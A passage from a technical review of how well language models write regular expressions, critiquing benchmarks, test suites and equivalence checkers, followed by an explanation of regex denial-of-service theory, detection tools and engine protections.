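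SemRegex used the same kind of network, but its training rewarded any regex equivalent to the reference. Ye and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not reproduce its results. InfeRE adapts T5, a language model already trained on general text, to build a regex in steps. It samples 40 answers from each of two models and chooses the most common, counting equivalent regexes as the same answer. Most of its lead over SemRegex on NL-RX-Turk came from T5, which reached 67.2% without the steps or the sampling. Only 53.4% of InfeRE's answers matched the reference text exactly, so a text comparison would have marked nearly a quarter of its correct regexes wrong.

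Other systems used example strings as well as descriptions. One of them, *TransRegex* (2020), writes a regex from the description and then repairs it to fit the examples. In the StructuredRegex paper, the best system that used both reached 48.2% on that dataset, but only 36.0% on descriptions by workers whose writing was not in its training data.

### When the reference is not what the user meant

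All these figures measure agreement with a reference regex, which may not match what users want. In the IP address example from Siddiq and colleagues, the user was thinking only of IPv4 addresses such as 192.0.2.1, but the model's regex also accepts IPv6 addresses such as 2001:db8::1. Accepting both would be better for many programs, but the benchmark counts the model's regex as wrong. The distinguishing string 2001:db8::1 proves that the two regexes differ, but whether the regex should accept it depends on the user.

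Sometimes a request contradicts what the user wants. *Multi-modal Synthesis of Regular Expressions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a Stack Overflow user who asked for at most 15 digits "before comma" and at most three after it. In the user's examples, every number with a decimal part used a full stop instead of a comma, so a model that followed the description literally would have failed. The description also didn't say whether whole numbers were acceptable, and only an example showed that they were.

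Chen and colleagues used the answers posted on Stack Overflow as references for 122 such tasks. When they gave some of these tasks to 20 programmers and computer science students, some participants chose a regex that fitted a different reading of the post, even with the user's examples.

A benchmark can limit the problem of ambiguity by labelling its descriptions. *NILE* (2026) separates descriptions of formal languages that fit only the intended language, those that fit only other languages, and those that could mean either. When it tests whether a model can judge equivalence, it counts any verdict as correct if the description could mean either. This is fairer than assuming one reading, but it requires someone to judge every description.

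### What tests let through

To address this, Siddiq and colleagues run tests as well. The regex that also covers IPv6 passes if the tests include only IPv4 addresses to accept and strings like "hello" to reject. It would fail again if the person who wrote the tests had thought to include an IPv6 address among the strings to reject.

Tests that allow different readings of a description also let plain mistakes through. The regex `\d{1,3}(\.\d{1,3}){3}` accepts 999.999.999.999, which is not an IP address, and it passes unless a test includes a number above 255. Both this regex and the one that covers IPv6 pass the tests without being equivalent to the reference. A count of subtle errors therefore includes some reasonable readings as well as real faults. To separate them, someone has to look at a string that the regex and the reference treat differently and decide whether the user would want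 it accepted.

The 2019 paper by Ye and colleagues gives an early idea of how much tests miss. Their best system received ten strings to accept and ten to reject for each task. On NL-RX-Turk, 98.9% of its regexes fitted all the strings but only 86.2% were equivalent to the reference, so about one in eight of the regexes that passed was wrong. On KB13, about one in ten of those that passed was wrong. The system had searched for regexes that fitted those same strings, so they were not an independent test. The strings to reject were also easy, because the researchers drew them at random from everything the reference rejects. For StructuredRegex, they made harder ones by slightly altering the reference and choosing strings that only the altered version accepts.

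Some systems work from examples alone, an approach that goes back decades. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm learns a regular language from the answers to questions about it. Chen and colleagues report that one implementation needed 679 questions to learn `[A-Za-z]+`, while their own tool found it from eight examples. Eight examples never determine a regex, so the tool's choice among the many that fit is a guess, and simple patterns are the easiest to guess.

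*RESYN* (Kim, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a regex guessed from examples fails on harder patterns. The paper's system splits the example strings into segments or groups, finds a regex for each and joins the results. The researchers also gave the examples to GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. On 1,752 regexes from RegExLib, a public library of user-contributed regexes, GPT-5's answer fitted all the examples 90.07% of the time, but it also classified every string in a held-out set correctly only 48.86% of the time.

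Kim and colleagues call the second figure "semantic accuracy", but it is still based on a finite set of strings, so the share of truly equivalent regexes could be lower. They also consider the measure harsh, since a model has no basis for choosing between `[a-z]*` and `[a-z]+` if the examples don't include the empty string.

Test scores can also rank a worse regex above a better one. In one case from Kim and colleagues, the target was one or two digits, optionally followed by a comma and one to three more digits, or else a fixed piece of text. One answer had the right structure but the wrong digit ranges, and scored 81.65, where 100 means perfect agreement with the target on the held-out strings. Another scored 90.45 even though it accepted a bare comma and rejected "12,3". They explain that the strings to reject were small edits of valid ones, which rarely expose a mistake in structure.

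### Synthetic or real references

A grammar can produce any number of regexes that no model saw in training, and their meaning is exact, but they are simpler than real ones. Kim and colleagues compared real and synthetic regexes after rewriting them all in a standard form, so the sizes here are not comparable with those in the earlier table. Real RegExLib regexes averaged 23.69 operators and symbols and 1.25 uses of alternation, against 6.45 and 0.04 in a synthetic dataset from earlier work. Even benchmarks based on real regexes can be misleading if researchers simplify the regexes first. A simplified version of RegExLib from the same team's earlier work averaged 11.04 operators and symbols, less than half the average for the real regexes.

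Kim and colleagues warn that models may fit these simplified structures and fail on real ones, and their results support this. Their model without the splitting step classified all held-out strings correctly for 82.34% of StructuredRegex tasks but only 30.99% of RegExLib tasks.

The comparison with GPT-5 supports the same conclusion. The full system, with only 29.6 million parameters, beat GPT-5 by 89.52% to 60.78% on StructuredRegex, but by only 50.29% to 48.86% on RegExLib. Kim and colleagues credit the system's design. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that its training data included other StructuredRegex regexes, so it had learned what that grammar tends to produce, as the first author of the StructuredRegex paper had. High scores on a synthetic benchmark may partly reflect such familiarity.

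Real-world reference regexes are as complex as the ones people use, but some are wrong. Siddiq and colleagues wrote extra test strings for 1,001 RegExLib entries that had passed an earlier check, and removed the 239 whose regexes failed. The descriptions can also be misleading. One that stayed in the dataset says the regex "allows only one preceding zero", but the reference regex rejects "01".

RegExLib and Stack Overflow have also been public for many years, so current models may have seen the questions and answers in training. A model that had memorized a faulty reference would score higher than one that worked out the right answer. None of these benchmark papers tests for memorization, so a high score on real references is hard to interpret without a comparison on new tasks.

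## How often language models write wrong regexes, and how often tests miss the error

Measuring how often tests miss an error requires running both the tests and an equivalence check on every generated regex. Two April 2024 papers by Siddiq and colleagues appear to contain the only such figures for language models working from English descriptions. About two thirds of the regexes that passed the tests were judged wrong by the equivalence check. The true share could be far lower, because the check failed to recognize even exact copies of the reference regex. Later studies of stronger models give firmer evidence that tests miss many errors, although most of these studies gave the models example strings instead of descriptions.

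### From 4,128 library entries to 762 tasks

On 16 August 2023, Siddiq and colleagues downloaded all 4,128 regexes on RegExLib, along with their descriptions and sample strings. They discarded entries with missing information or a vague, vulgar or non-English description, as well as regexes that detect only one word or misclassified their own sample strings. The remaining 1,001 entries had about four strings each. The researchers wrote more, aiming for 13 strings to accept and 12 to reject per entry, and kept the 762 entries whose regex still classified every string correctly.

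Every task has two prompts. The original prompt is the library's own description, which can be as short as "SQL date format tester." The researchers wrote the refined prompt, which describes the task more clearly and lists three strings the regex should accept and two it should reject. Those five strings come from the test suite, so the refined prompt gives the model about a fifth of the tests in advance.

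The first paper tested four models from three families. The smallest was a version of Google's T5 with 220 million parameters and extra training on KB13. Another was Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The other two were OpenAI's Text-DaVinci-003 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each model wrote ten regexes per task at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

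In the second paper, Siddiq and colleagues dropped Text-DaVinci-003 and ran the other three models at six temperatures from 0 to 1. With two prompts for each of 762 tasks and ten attempts per prompt at each temperature, the three models produced 274,320 regexes.

### The estimate behind pass@k

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a score from a single attempt is noisy. The pass@k measure estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. For each task, the estimate is

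1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of regexes the model generated, c is the number that passed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k regexes picked at random from the n all fail. The score for a model is the average over all tasks.

Suppose that 3 of 10 regexes pass. Of the C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three regexes, C(7, 3) = 35 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. For k = 1 the estimate is 0.3, the share of regexes that passed. Checking only the first three regexes would give 0 or 1, depending on the order in which the model wrote them. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)³, gives 0.66 and underestimates pass@3 on average.

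To keep DFA-EQ@k as earlier work had defined it, Siddiq and colleagues did not use this estimator but checked whether any of the first k regexes was equivalent to the reference. DFA-EQ@1 is therefore based on 762 regexes per model and prompt, and pass@1 on 7,620.

The rate of subtle errors, meaning regexes that pass the tests but are wrong, has to be calculated from the scores at k = 1. Every equivalent regex should also pass the tests, so this rate should equal pass@1 minus DFA-EQ@1. At k = 10, the same subtraction gives the share of tasks on which at least one regex passed but none was equivalent.

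### What the models scored

These are the first paper's results for the original prompts:

| Model | Did not compile | Exact match | DFA-EQ@1 | DFA-EQ@10 | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on KB13 | 62.68% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Phi-1.5 | 24.58% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Text-DaVinci-003 | 14.57% | 16.7% | 7.6% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (June 2023) | 11.55% | 33.9% | 11.8% | 19.2% | 33.4% | 52.5% |

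Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to the reference, character for character.

The tests alone give a lower bound on the error rate. Every reference regex passes all its tests, so a generated regex that fails one can't be equivalent to the reference. Of GPT-3.5-Turbo's regexes, 11.55% did not compile, about 55% compiled but failed a test, and 33.4% passed. So at least 66.6% were wrong, judged against the reference.

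T5's scores show that training on synthetic benchmarks does little to prepare a model for real requests. T5 was trained on KB13, where systems of a similar size reach about 80%, but it solved almost none of the RegExLib tasks.

The second paper shows how GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores changed with temperature:

| Temperature | Original prompt: exact match | pass@1 | DFA-EQ@1 | Refined prompt: exact match | pass@1 | DFA-EQ@1 |
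|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 24.93% | 24.41% | 8.40% | 38.06% | 35.83% | 12.07% |
| 0.2 | 22.97% | 24.84% | 8.92% | 36.61% | 35.94% | 11.68% |
| 0.4 | 22.44% | 24.17% | 8.14% | 38.45% | 35.87% | 11.81% |
| 0.6 | 21.13% | 24.08% | 7.87% | 36.88% | 34.92% | 11.55% |
| 0.8 | 34.12% | 33.57% | 11.81% | 33.46% | 33.73% | 10.37% |
| 1.0 | 18.50% | 22.26% | 6.04% | 31.36% | 32.64% | 9.58% |

Refined prompts raised pass@1 by 10 to 12 points at every temperature except 0.8, where they made almost no difference because the original prompts scored about ten points higher than at 0.6 or 1.0. Randomness in the output is unlikely to explain a jump that large. Using the refined prompts by mistake in the original-prompt run at 0.8 would produce this pattern, but neither paper mentions such a mistake. The first paper used only a temperature of 0.8, so its pass@1 of 33.4% is probably too high for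 the original descriptions. Results at the other temperatures suggest about 24%.

### Why the gap is not a subtle error rate

GPT-3.5-Turbo had a pass@1 of 33.4% and a DFA-EQ@1 of 11.8%. By these scores, 21.6% of all its regexes passed the tests but were not equivalent to the reference regex, which is 65% of those that passed. This may mean that the tests missed errors. Siddiq and colleagues instead take the gap to show that regexes with different meanings can solve the same problem, as when a regex for IP addresses also accepts IPv6. Both readings depend on the DFA-EQ scores being right.

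GPT-3.5-Turbo's exact-match and DFA-EQ scores cannot both be correct if they were computed on the same answers. Identical regexes match the same strings, so exact match can never be higher than DFA-EQ. Yet in all twelve of the model's settings, exact match was higher than DFA-EQ@1, and higher even than DFA-EQ@10, which gives the model ten chances.

The results at temperature 0 are the easiest to check because the percentages convert into whole tasks. At that setting, pass@1 equals pass@10 and DFA-EQ@1 equals DFA-EQ@10, so all the answers to a task evidently got the same verdict. With the original prompts, the model copied the reference exactly on 190 of the 762 tasks, but the checker found an equivalent regex on only 64, so it missed at least 126 copies. With the refined prompts, it identified at most 92 of 290 copies. In both cases it missed at least about two thirds of the copies.

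The most likely cause is syntax that the checker could not parse. The released code passes each pair of regexes to a separate Java program, which the second paper credits to Park and colleagues, and it may count a pair as different whenever that program fails. This is an inference, because the papers do not explain the discrepancy, but the T5 results support it. On the original prompts, T5's DFA-EQ@10 was 1.1% and its pass@10 was only 0.1%. So on about seven tasks, the checker accepted a regex that failed the tests. This should be impossible, because the reference passes every test and an equivalent regex would too.

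A difference in notation would explain this. KB13 uses `&` and `~` as operators, but Python treats both as ordinary characters, according to the documentation of *regexbench*, an open-source regex checker. A checker built for KB13's notation could find one of T5's regexes equivalent to the reference even though it failed its tests in Python. The same checker might not support much of the syntax that people use on RegExLib.

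Newer software also has this problem, but to a lesser extent. The August 2026 release of *regexbench* can parse 86.6% of the 762 references. If unsupported syntax explains the earlier results, the older checker must have supported far less syntax. *regexbench* also reports two DFA-EQ scores, one that counts undecided comparisons as failures and one that excludes them. If the 2024 papers had done the same, readers could have seen how much of the gap came from the checker.

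The exact-match scores are not fully reliable either. At temperature 0, 190 answers exactly matched the reference, but only 186 answers passed the tests, so at least four exact matches failed tests that the reference passes. With refined prompts, at least 17 did. The scripts may have cleaned up the model's output differently for the two measures.

Even so, the exact-match scores suggest a very different rate of subtle errors. If copies of the reference pass the tests, as they should, nearly all the answers that passed at temperature 0 were copies, so almost none of them can have been subtly wrong. The DFA-EQ score implies instead that 122 of the 186 passing answers (66%) were wrong. The published figures aren't enough to determine which rate is closer to the truth.

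So many exact copies also suggest memorization. Many different regexes can do the same task, and a model working from a one-line description would rarely match someone else's exactly. Siddiq and colleagues suspected memorization for a weaker reason: GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly better with the original prompts than with the refined ones. That happened at temperature 0.8, where the results were unusual, and the refined prompts did better at every other temperature.

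### What 25 tests let through

Some of the references are themselves examples of errors that the tests missed. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026), which reuses the dataset, prints the reference for a task that asks for positive integers:

```
^\d+([^.,])?$
```

The part in parentheses allows one extra character at the end, as long as it isn't a full stop or a comma, so the regex accepts "34x". It passed all its tests, so none of the test strings it had to reject can be a number followed by a single letter. A model that answered `^\d+$` would be right, but an equivalence check against the reference would count it as wrong. Another reference, `^\d+\/?\d*$`, is meant to validate fractions and betting odds such as 10/1, but it also accepts "10/".

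The tests and the equivalence check may also have used different matching conventions. *regexbench* found that all the reference regexes pass their tests under partial matching, but 46 of the 762 fail under full matching, so the tests assume partial matching. A checker that compares whole strings treats `\d+` and `^\d+$` as equivalent, although under partial matching only the first accepts "-34".

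### Strings from real software

Stronger models do much better on tests, at least when given the tests. In *Is Reuse All You Need?*, Çakar, Burmane and colleagues (2025) collected regexes and the strings developers use them on by modifying the software that runs Java, JavaScript and Python programs to record both. With entries from RegExLib, this gave 55,137 tasks, a dataset they named RegexCompositionBench. They used a sample of 11,042 tasks, 5,608 for full matching and 5,434 for partial matching.

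The models were given only the strings to accept and reject, with no description. For each task, they had to write three regexes: a strict one, a loose one and one in between. If a regex misclassified a string, the model was given the mistake and could try again, up to three times. The best of the nine language models was OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025. Çakar and colleagues compared it with two other methods. One searches a database of 334,716 existing regexes for those that fit the strings. The other, an older program called RFixer, starts from `.*` and changes it until it fits the strings.

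| Method | Full matching: strings classified correctly | Similarity to developer's regex | Partial matching: strings classified correctly | Similarity to developer's regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.1% | 0.65 | 74.9% | 0.38 |
| Search of existing regexes | 98.1% | 0.57 | 65.1% | 0.42 |
| RFixer | 88.0% | 0.46 | 55.9% | 0.53 |

Çakar and colleagues describe the results for full matching as near-perfect and much better than GPT-3.5's in the earlier studies, but the two sets of scores measure different things. Their accuracy is the average share of strings that a regex classifies correctly. A regex that gets 24 of 25 strings right scores 96% on this measure but counts as a failure in pass@1. The model had also seen the strings and had up to three chances to correct its mistakes, so the 97.1% accuracy mainly shows how well it can fit known examples.

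The similarity scores suggest that fitting the strings is weak evidence that a regex matches the developer's. For partial matching, ranking the methods by similarity exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy, so a developer who chose the method with the best test results would get the regexes that behave least like the ones developers wrote.

### How to read a similarity of 0.65

Çakar and colleagues estimated similarity from sample strings, using an adapted version of EGRET, a tool that generates difficult test strings for a regex. EGRET builds an automaton, removes the transitions that loop back, and follows every remaining path from start to finish. At each character class it picks characters on and just outside the boundary, so for `[b-d]` it might try a, b, d and e.

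The researchers generate one set of strings from the developer's regex and another from the candidate. For each set, they calculate the share of strings on which the two regexes agree, then average the two shares. Using both sets matters when one regex matches every string the other does, plus more. For example, the developer's regex might be `a*` and the candidate `a*|b*`. If the strings from `a*` are the empty string, "a" and "aa", the regexes agree on all three. If the candidate's strings also include "b" and "bb", the regexes agree on three of five. The similarity is the average of 1 and 0.6, which is 0.8.

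A score below 1 means that two regexes differ, because at least one string distinguishes them. But an average of 0.65 doesn't show how many regexes were wrong. Most could have been perfect and the rest very different, or all could have been somewhat wrong.

Asking for strict and loose versions also lowers the average. If the developer's regex is `\d{3}-\d{4}`, a strict candidate might be `555-\d{4}` and a loose one `[\d-]+`. Both follow the prompt, but neither is equivalent to the developer's regex. If three regexes match different sets of strings, at most one can be equivalent to the developer's, so even a model whose middle version was always right would score below 1.

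Sometimes the developer's regex is worse than the model's. In one task that Çakar and colleagues print, the regex has to match loopback addresses, the IP addresses starting with 127 that a computer uses to contact itself. The developer's regex allows any one to three digits in each of the other positions, so it accepts 127.999.999.999. The regex from o3-mini correctly allows nothing above 255, but its similarity score is lower because it differs from the developer's.

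### Errors that only new strings expose

Holding some strings back from the model gives a cleaner measure of what tests miss. Kim and colleagues scored each regex on the examples given to the model and again on the held-back strings. As the previous section showed, many regexes that fit every given example fail on new strings.

Held-out strings give only a lower bound on the errors, because a regex can pass them and still be wrong on other strings. The models in that study received no English description of what to match, so many of the failures may be guesses that one sentence would have prevented. The error rate for ordinary requests could therefore be much lower.

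For requests in English, the most useful recent figures come from *NILE*, which avoids both faulty references and unfair readings of ambiguous descriptions. The researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, to write regexes from students' descriptions of simple languages, such as the strings that contain "aaa". An answer counted as right if it fitted any plausible reading of the description, even if the student had misunderstood the exercise.

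On the three languages the researchers had used to develop their prompts, 681 of 711 regexes were right, an error rate of 4.2%. On three languages they had not looked at beforehand, 484 of 585 were right, an error rate of 17.3%. These languages use only two or three letters and have short definitions, such as an even number of a's followed by an odd number of b's. Real requests are usually more complex, though they rarely involve such counting. The prompt also told the model to follow the structure of the student's sentence, which may have caused some of the errors. The researchers ran no tests on the regexes, so the study gives an error rate for a recent model but no subtle error rate.

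Researchers can also avoid doubtful references by having software derive them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) does this for access control policies, which are rules about who may use which data. Software works out an exact regex for what a policy allows, and a language model writes a shorter regex from sample strings. The overlap between the two is the number of strings that both accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. It was 0.824 with 100 sample strings and 0.889 with 1,000, but fell when the model was given more than that. The researchers suspect that the model starts to fit the sample strings too closely. If so, adding examples to a prompt will not reliably remove the remaining errors.

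### Learning from counterexamples

Examples may help more if they target the model's mistakes. Liu, Sala and colleagues tested this in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (June 2026). A model sees strings labelled "accept" or "reject" and proposes a regex. Software then compares the proposal with a hidden target regex. If the two aren't equivalent, it returns strings that only one of them matches, and the model tries again. A run succeeds only if the final regex is equivalent to the target, so a wrong regex can't count as a success by passing a limited set of tests.

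The researchers generated one set of targets at random from the textbook operators and the letters a, b and c, and took another from KB13. They sorted the targets by star depth, which is how deeply the `*` operators are nested. For example, `a*` has a star depth of 1 and `(a*b)*` has a depth of 2.

They compared three methods:

- **Random strings.** The model gets randomly sampled labelled strings, starting with three and increasing to as many as 3,000.
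- **Counterexamples.** The model starts with up to eight labelled strings and gets up to 250 distinguishing strings per round, for up to 12 rounds.
- **Counterexamples with reflection and repair.** The model also explains what was wrong with its last attempt, and gets up to three tries per round to fix invalid syntax or misclassified strings.

The software groups strings that expose the same mistake, which avoids long lists of near-identical counterexamples. For example, `S[0-9]#run` stands for ten strings, including "S2#run" and "S8#run".

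In the main experiment, gpt-oss-120b made three attempts at each of 21 random targets per star depth. All three methods succeeded every time on targets without a star. At depth 3, the model found the right regex in 27.0% of runs with random strings, 61.9% with counterexamples, and 77.8% with counterexamples plus reflection and repair. At depth 4, the rates were 3.2%, 23.8% and 38.1%. The KB13 targets showed the same pattern, with success at depth 2 rising from 38.9% to 74.1% under the full method. Unlike the random targets, which were new, the KB13 targets may have been in the models' training data.

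Liu and colleagues also compared several models on the random targets. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate with random strings and the second is the rate with counterexamples, reflection and repair:

| Model | Star depth 1 | Star depth 2 | Star depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 28.6% / 61.9% | 14.3% / 38.1% | 14.3% / 38.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 52.4% / 100% | 14.3% / 85.7% | 19.0% / 76.2% |
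| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning effort (2026) | 38.1% / 90.5% | 14.3% / 47.6% | 14.3% / 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort (2026) | 90.5% / 100% | 71.4% / 95.2% | 75.0% / 85.7% |

Each model had one run per target in this comparison, so a single regex changes a score by about five percentage points. The two GPT-5.4 rows differ by far more than that could explain. At depth 2 with random strings, the model's error rate was 28.6% or 85.7%, depending only on how much reasoning it did. Reports of error rates for AI-written regexes therefore need to give the reasoning setting as well as the model.

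Random strings work poorly here, and ordinary tests miss subtle errors, because two regexes can agree on nearly all strings. Even thousands of random strings may not include one that only one of the regexes matches. When the software returned its counterexamples without grouping them, gpt-oss-120b's success rate at depth 2 fell from 85.7% to 47.6%.

Some failures are obvious errors. Liu and colleagues added the repair step because models sometimes proposed invalid regexes or ones that contradicted the examples in the prompt. The success rates don't separate these failures from regexes that fitted every example but were still wrong. In a separate experiment with simpler counterexamples, just explaining the required syntax and answer format raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate at depth 1 from 14.3% to 71.4%, so many of the failures without that explanation came from notation. The same problem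 could affect other studies too, since a model that writes valid regexes in the wrong dialect can appear to have misunderstood the task.

Developers seldom have a target regex to generate counterexamples from, and if they did, they wouldn't need a generated one. Liu and colleagues note that the feedback could instead come from test cases or from other properties the right answer must have. This feedback would be weaker because it could reveal only violations of what someone had thought to specify. Even with exact feedback, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort found the right regex for only 85.7% of targets at star depth 4.

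## How software decides whether a regex is open to denial of service

An equivalence check treats `^(a+)+$` and `^a+$` as the same regex, although the first can stall a backtracking engine. A ReDoS checker looks for regexes like the first. Theory determines exactly which regexes are slow in a simple model of a backtracking engine. But real engines differ from the model, and researchers don't agree on how slow a regex must be to count as vulnerable, so checkers often classify the same regex differently.

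### Why a failed match can take so long

When a backtracking engine tries to match `^(a+)+$` against "aaab", the inner `a+` matches a group of one or more a's and the outer `+` repeats the group. The engine can therefore split the three a's in four ways: aaa, aa·a, a·aa and a·a·a. A run of n a's has n − 1 gaps, and each gap either separates two groups or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the run. The b at the end makes every split fail, but a simple backtracking engine doesn't record failures, so it tries them all.

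The matcher also tries every way of splitting the first part of the run, since the outer `+` may stop early. That makes 2ⁿ − 1 attempts, which is more than a billion for 30 a's, and each further a doubles the number. The first attempt succeeds if the final b is missing, so tests with valid strings never reveal the problem, and neither do tests with short invalid strings.

The work for `^a*a*$` grows only quadratically with the length of the string, as McClurg and colleagues' example showed. For a string of n a's followed by a b, the engine makes (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 attempts. It makes 496 attempts for 30 a's, about 500,000 for 1,000 and about five billion for 100,000. A string ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times as much work. A third `a*` would make the growth cubic.

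Partial matching can make even a single loop slow. The regex `a+$` is harmless under full matching. But when an engine searches for it in a long run of a's followed by a b, it starts at the first a, fails, starts again at the second, and so on, which also takes quadratic time. The matching convention can therefore determine whether a regex is slow, as well as whether two regexes are equivalent.

### Ambiguity in an automaton

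The theory describes this in terms of ambiguity. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (Liu, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) defines the degree of ambiguity of an NFA on a string as the number of different routes by which it can accept the string. An NFA may have at most one route for any string, a number that stays below a fixed limit, or a number that grows without limit as strings get longer. *Improving Developers' Understanding of Regex Denial of Service Tools* (2022) links unlimited ambiguity to slow backtracking.

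How fast the number of routes grows depends on the shape of the NFA:

- It grows exponentially if some state has two different routes back to itself that read the same string. In `^(a+)+$`, the machine can read the next a by continuing the current group or by starting a new one, and it ends up in the same place. Each repetition doubles the number of routes.
- It grows polynomially if no state has this property, but one string can lead from a state p back to p, from p to a different state q, and from q back to q. In `^a*a*$`, p is the first loop, q is the second, and the string is "a". The machine can move from p to q at any point in the run.

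Counting only accepting routes understates the engine's work. For n a's, `a*a*` has only n + 1 accepting routes, but the engine makes about n²/2 attempts because it also tries routes that stop too early. To count those too, theorists add an accepting state that the machine can enter from any other state and that reads the rest of the string. Backtracking time grows no faster than the number of routes in this enlarged machine, as long as the original NFA has no loop made only of empty moves.

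Software can test both conditions by applying the product construction from the equivalence check to copies of one NFA. If two copies start in the same state, read the same string, separate and meet again in that first state, the growth is exponential. The polynomial condition needs three copies. An NFA with m states has only m² pairs and m³ triples of states, so this test is fast even in the worst case, unlike the test for equivalence. *Static Analysis for Regular Expression Exponential Runtime via Substructural Logics* (2014) similarly tests for exponential time by checking which states a machine can reach.

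An ambiguous regex is slow only on an input with a beginning that leads to the ambiguous part, a piece to repeat, and an ending that makes every route fail. `^(a+)+` is as ambiguous as `^(a+)+$`, but under partial matching its first attempt succeeds on any string that starts with `a`. To prove that every route fails, a checker must track all the states the NFA could be in, which again requires the subset construction, with its exponential worst case.

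Another part of the regex can end the match before the engine reaches a slow loop. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Effective ReDoS Detection by Principled Vulnerability Modeling and Exploit Generation*, give the example of `a|[ab](c+)+d`. If the input is an `a` followed by many `c`s, the first branch matches the `a` and the engine stops before it reaches the loop. An input that starts with `b` does reach it. Their checker, RENGAR, accounts for such early matches. When they switched that feature off, it missed 27% of the slow regexes it had found before.

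The theory also assumes that every step takes a fixed amount of time, which isn't true of backreferences. One example is `(a*)\1b`, matched from the start of a run of n a's. Its automaton has no overlapping loops, so a checker that looks only for ambiguity reports it as safe. But if the group has captured k a's, the engine may have to compare k characters to match `\1`. It does this for every k up to n/2, so the total time is quadratic in n. Liu, Çakar and colleagues worked out which regexes with backreferences behave this way and built a checker for them.

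### The five patterns in ReDoSHunter

Many checkers look for patterns in the text of the regex that usually produce ambiguity. One of the best known is ReDoSHunter, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of the same name. It looks for five patterns, and a later paper by the same lead author, Li, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RegexScalpel*, describes similar ones in plain terms. The examples here are textbook regexes:

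| Pattern | Description | Example | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested quantifiers (NQ) | a repetition inside a repetition | `^(a+)+$` | exponential |
| Exponential overlapping disjunction (EOD) | a repeated choice whose options overlap | `^(a\|a)+$` | exponential |
| Exponential overlapping adjacency (EOA) | a repeated group in which two neighbouring parts overlap | `^(a?a)+$` | exponential |
| Polynomial overlapping adjacency (POA) | two neighbouring repetitions that overlap | `^a*a*$` | quadratic |
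| Starting with a large quantifier (SLQ) | a search that begins with a long repetition | `a+$` | quadratic |

A regex can fit one of these patterns and be safe, or fit none of them and be vulnerable. `^(a+b)+$` has nested repetition, but every group has to end in a b, so there is only one way to split any string. Wang and colleagues point out that `^(a|ab)+$` fits ReDoSHunter's EOD pattern because both options start with an a. It is harmless, since each b can only belong with the a before it. `^(a(b|b)c)+$` can take exponential time but fits none of the five patterns, because the overlapping choice sits between two other characters inside the loop.

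### Engines, input limits and attackers

Even correctly judging a regex isn't enough to determine whether the program using it is at risk. Bhuiyan and colleagues list three conditions for an attack: an engine that backtracks, a slow regex, and an attacker whose input reaches that regex.

Some engines avoid the problem by never backtracking. Those of Go and Rust keep track of every state the NFA could be in and read the string once, so their running time grows linearly with its length. In return, they don't support backreferences or lookaround. Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed the main engines of nine languages:

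| Language | Protection | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Go, Rust | engine that never backtracks | yes |
| Ruby, since 3.2 (2022) | memoization, plus a time limit | memoization is |
| Java, since 9 | limited caching of results | yes |
| PHP, Perl | limits on backtracking or recursion; Perl also caches results | yes |
| C# (.NET) | time limit (2012), non-backtracking engine (2022) | no |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | non-backtracking engine (2020) | no |
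| Python | none | – |

Unlike the simple engine, an engine with memoization records each combination of state and position from which the match has failed, and never tries it again. For a given regex, the number of combinations grows linearly with the string's length, so `^(a+)+$` becomes fast. Ruby doesn't apply memoization to regexes that use extended features, so it also offers a time limit.

To test the protections, Bhuiyan and colleagues sampled 1,000 regexes that a set of older checkers had predicted to be slow, half of them exponential. They ran attack strings on old and new versions of the engines, switching on any protection that was off by default. Far fewer regexes were slow in the new versions. Exponential cases disappeared in C# and JavaScript but not in Ruby or Java, and polynomial cases remained in JavaScript and Java. These results contradict the claim by Mahassadi, Khoury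 and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, that Ruby 3.2 makes ReDoS impossible. GitHub's *What is ReDoS, and how do you fix it?* more accurately says that the changes in Java and Ruby make it less likely.

An engine that never backtracks can also be slow. In *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful*, Turoňová, Holík and colleagues attack such engines with counted repetitions such as `(ab){100}`, which can make the DFA slow to simulate. In the earlier example `(a|b)*a(a|b){9}`, a count of only 9 produces a DFA with 1,024 states. A checker designed for backtracking engines doesn't test for this, and Su, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat it as a separate problem in *Towards an Effective Method of ReDoS Detection for Non-backtracking Engines*.

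Input length matters much more for quadratic regexes than for exponential ones. A few dozen characters are enough for the exponential regex `^(a+)+$` to stall an engine, so no practical limit on input length helps. With the quadratic `^a*a*$`, an engine makes about 32 million attempts on 8,000 characters and five billion on 100,000. Two common web servers, nginx and Apache Tomcat, limit request headers to about 8,000 characters, while one study that Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed used inputs of 100,000 to a million characters to cause a ten-second delay.

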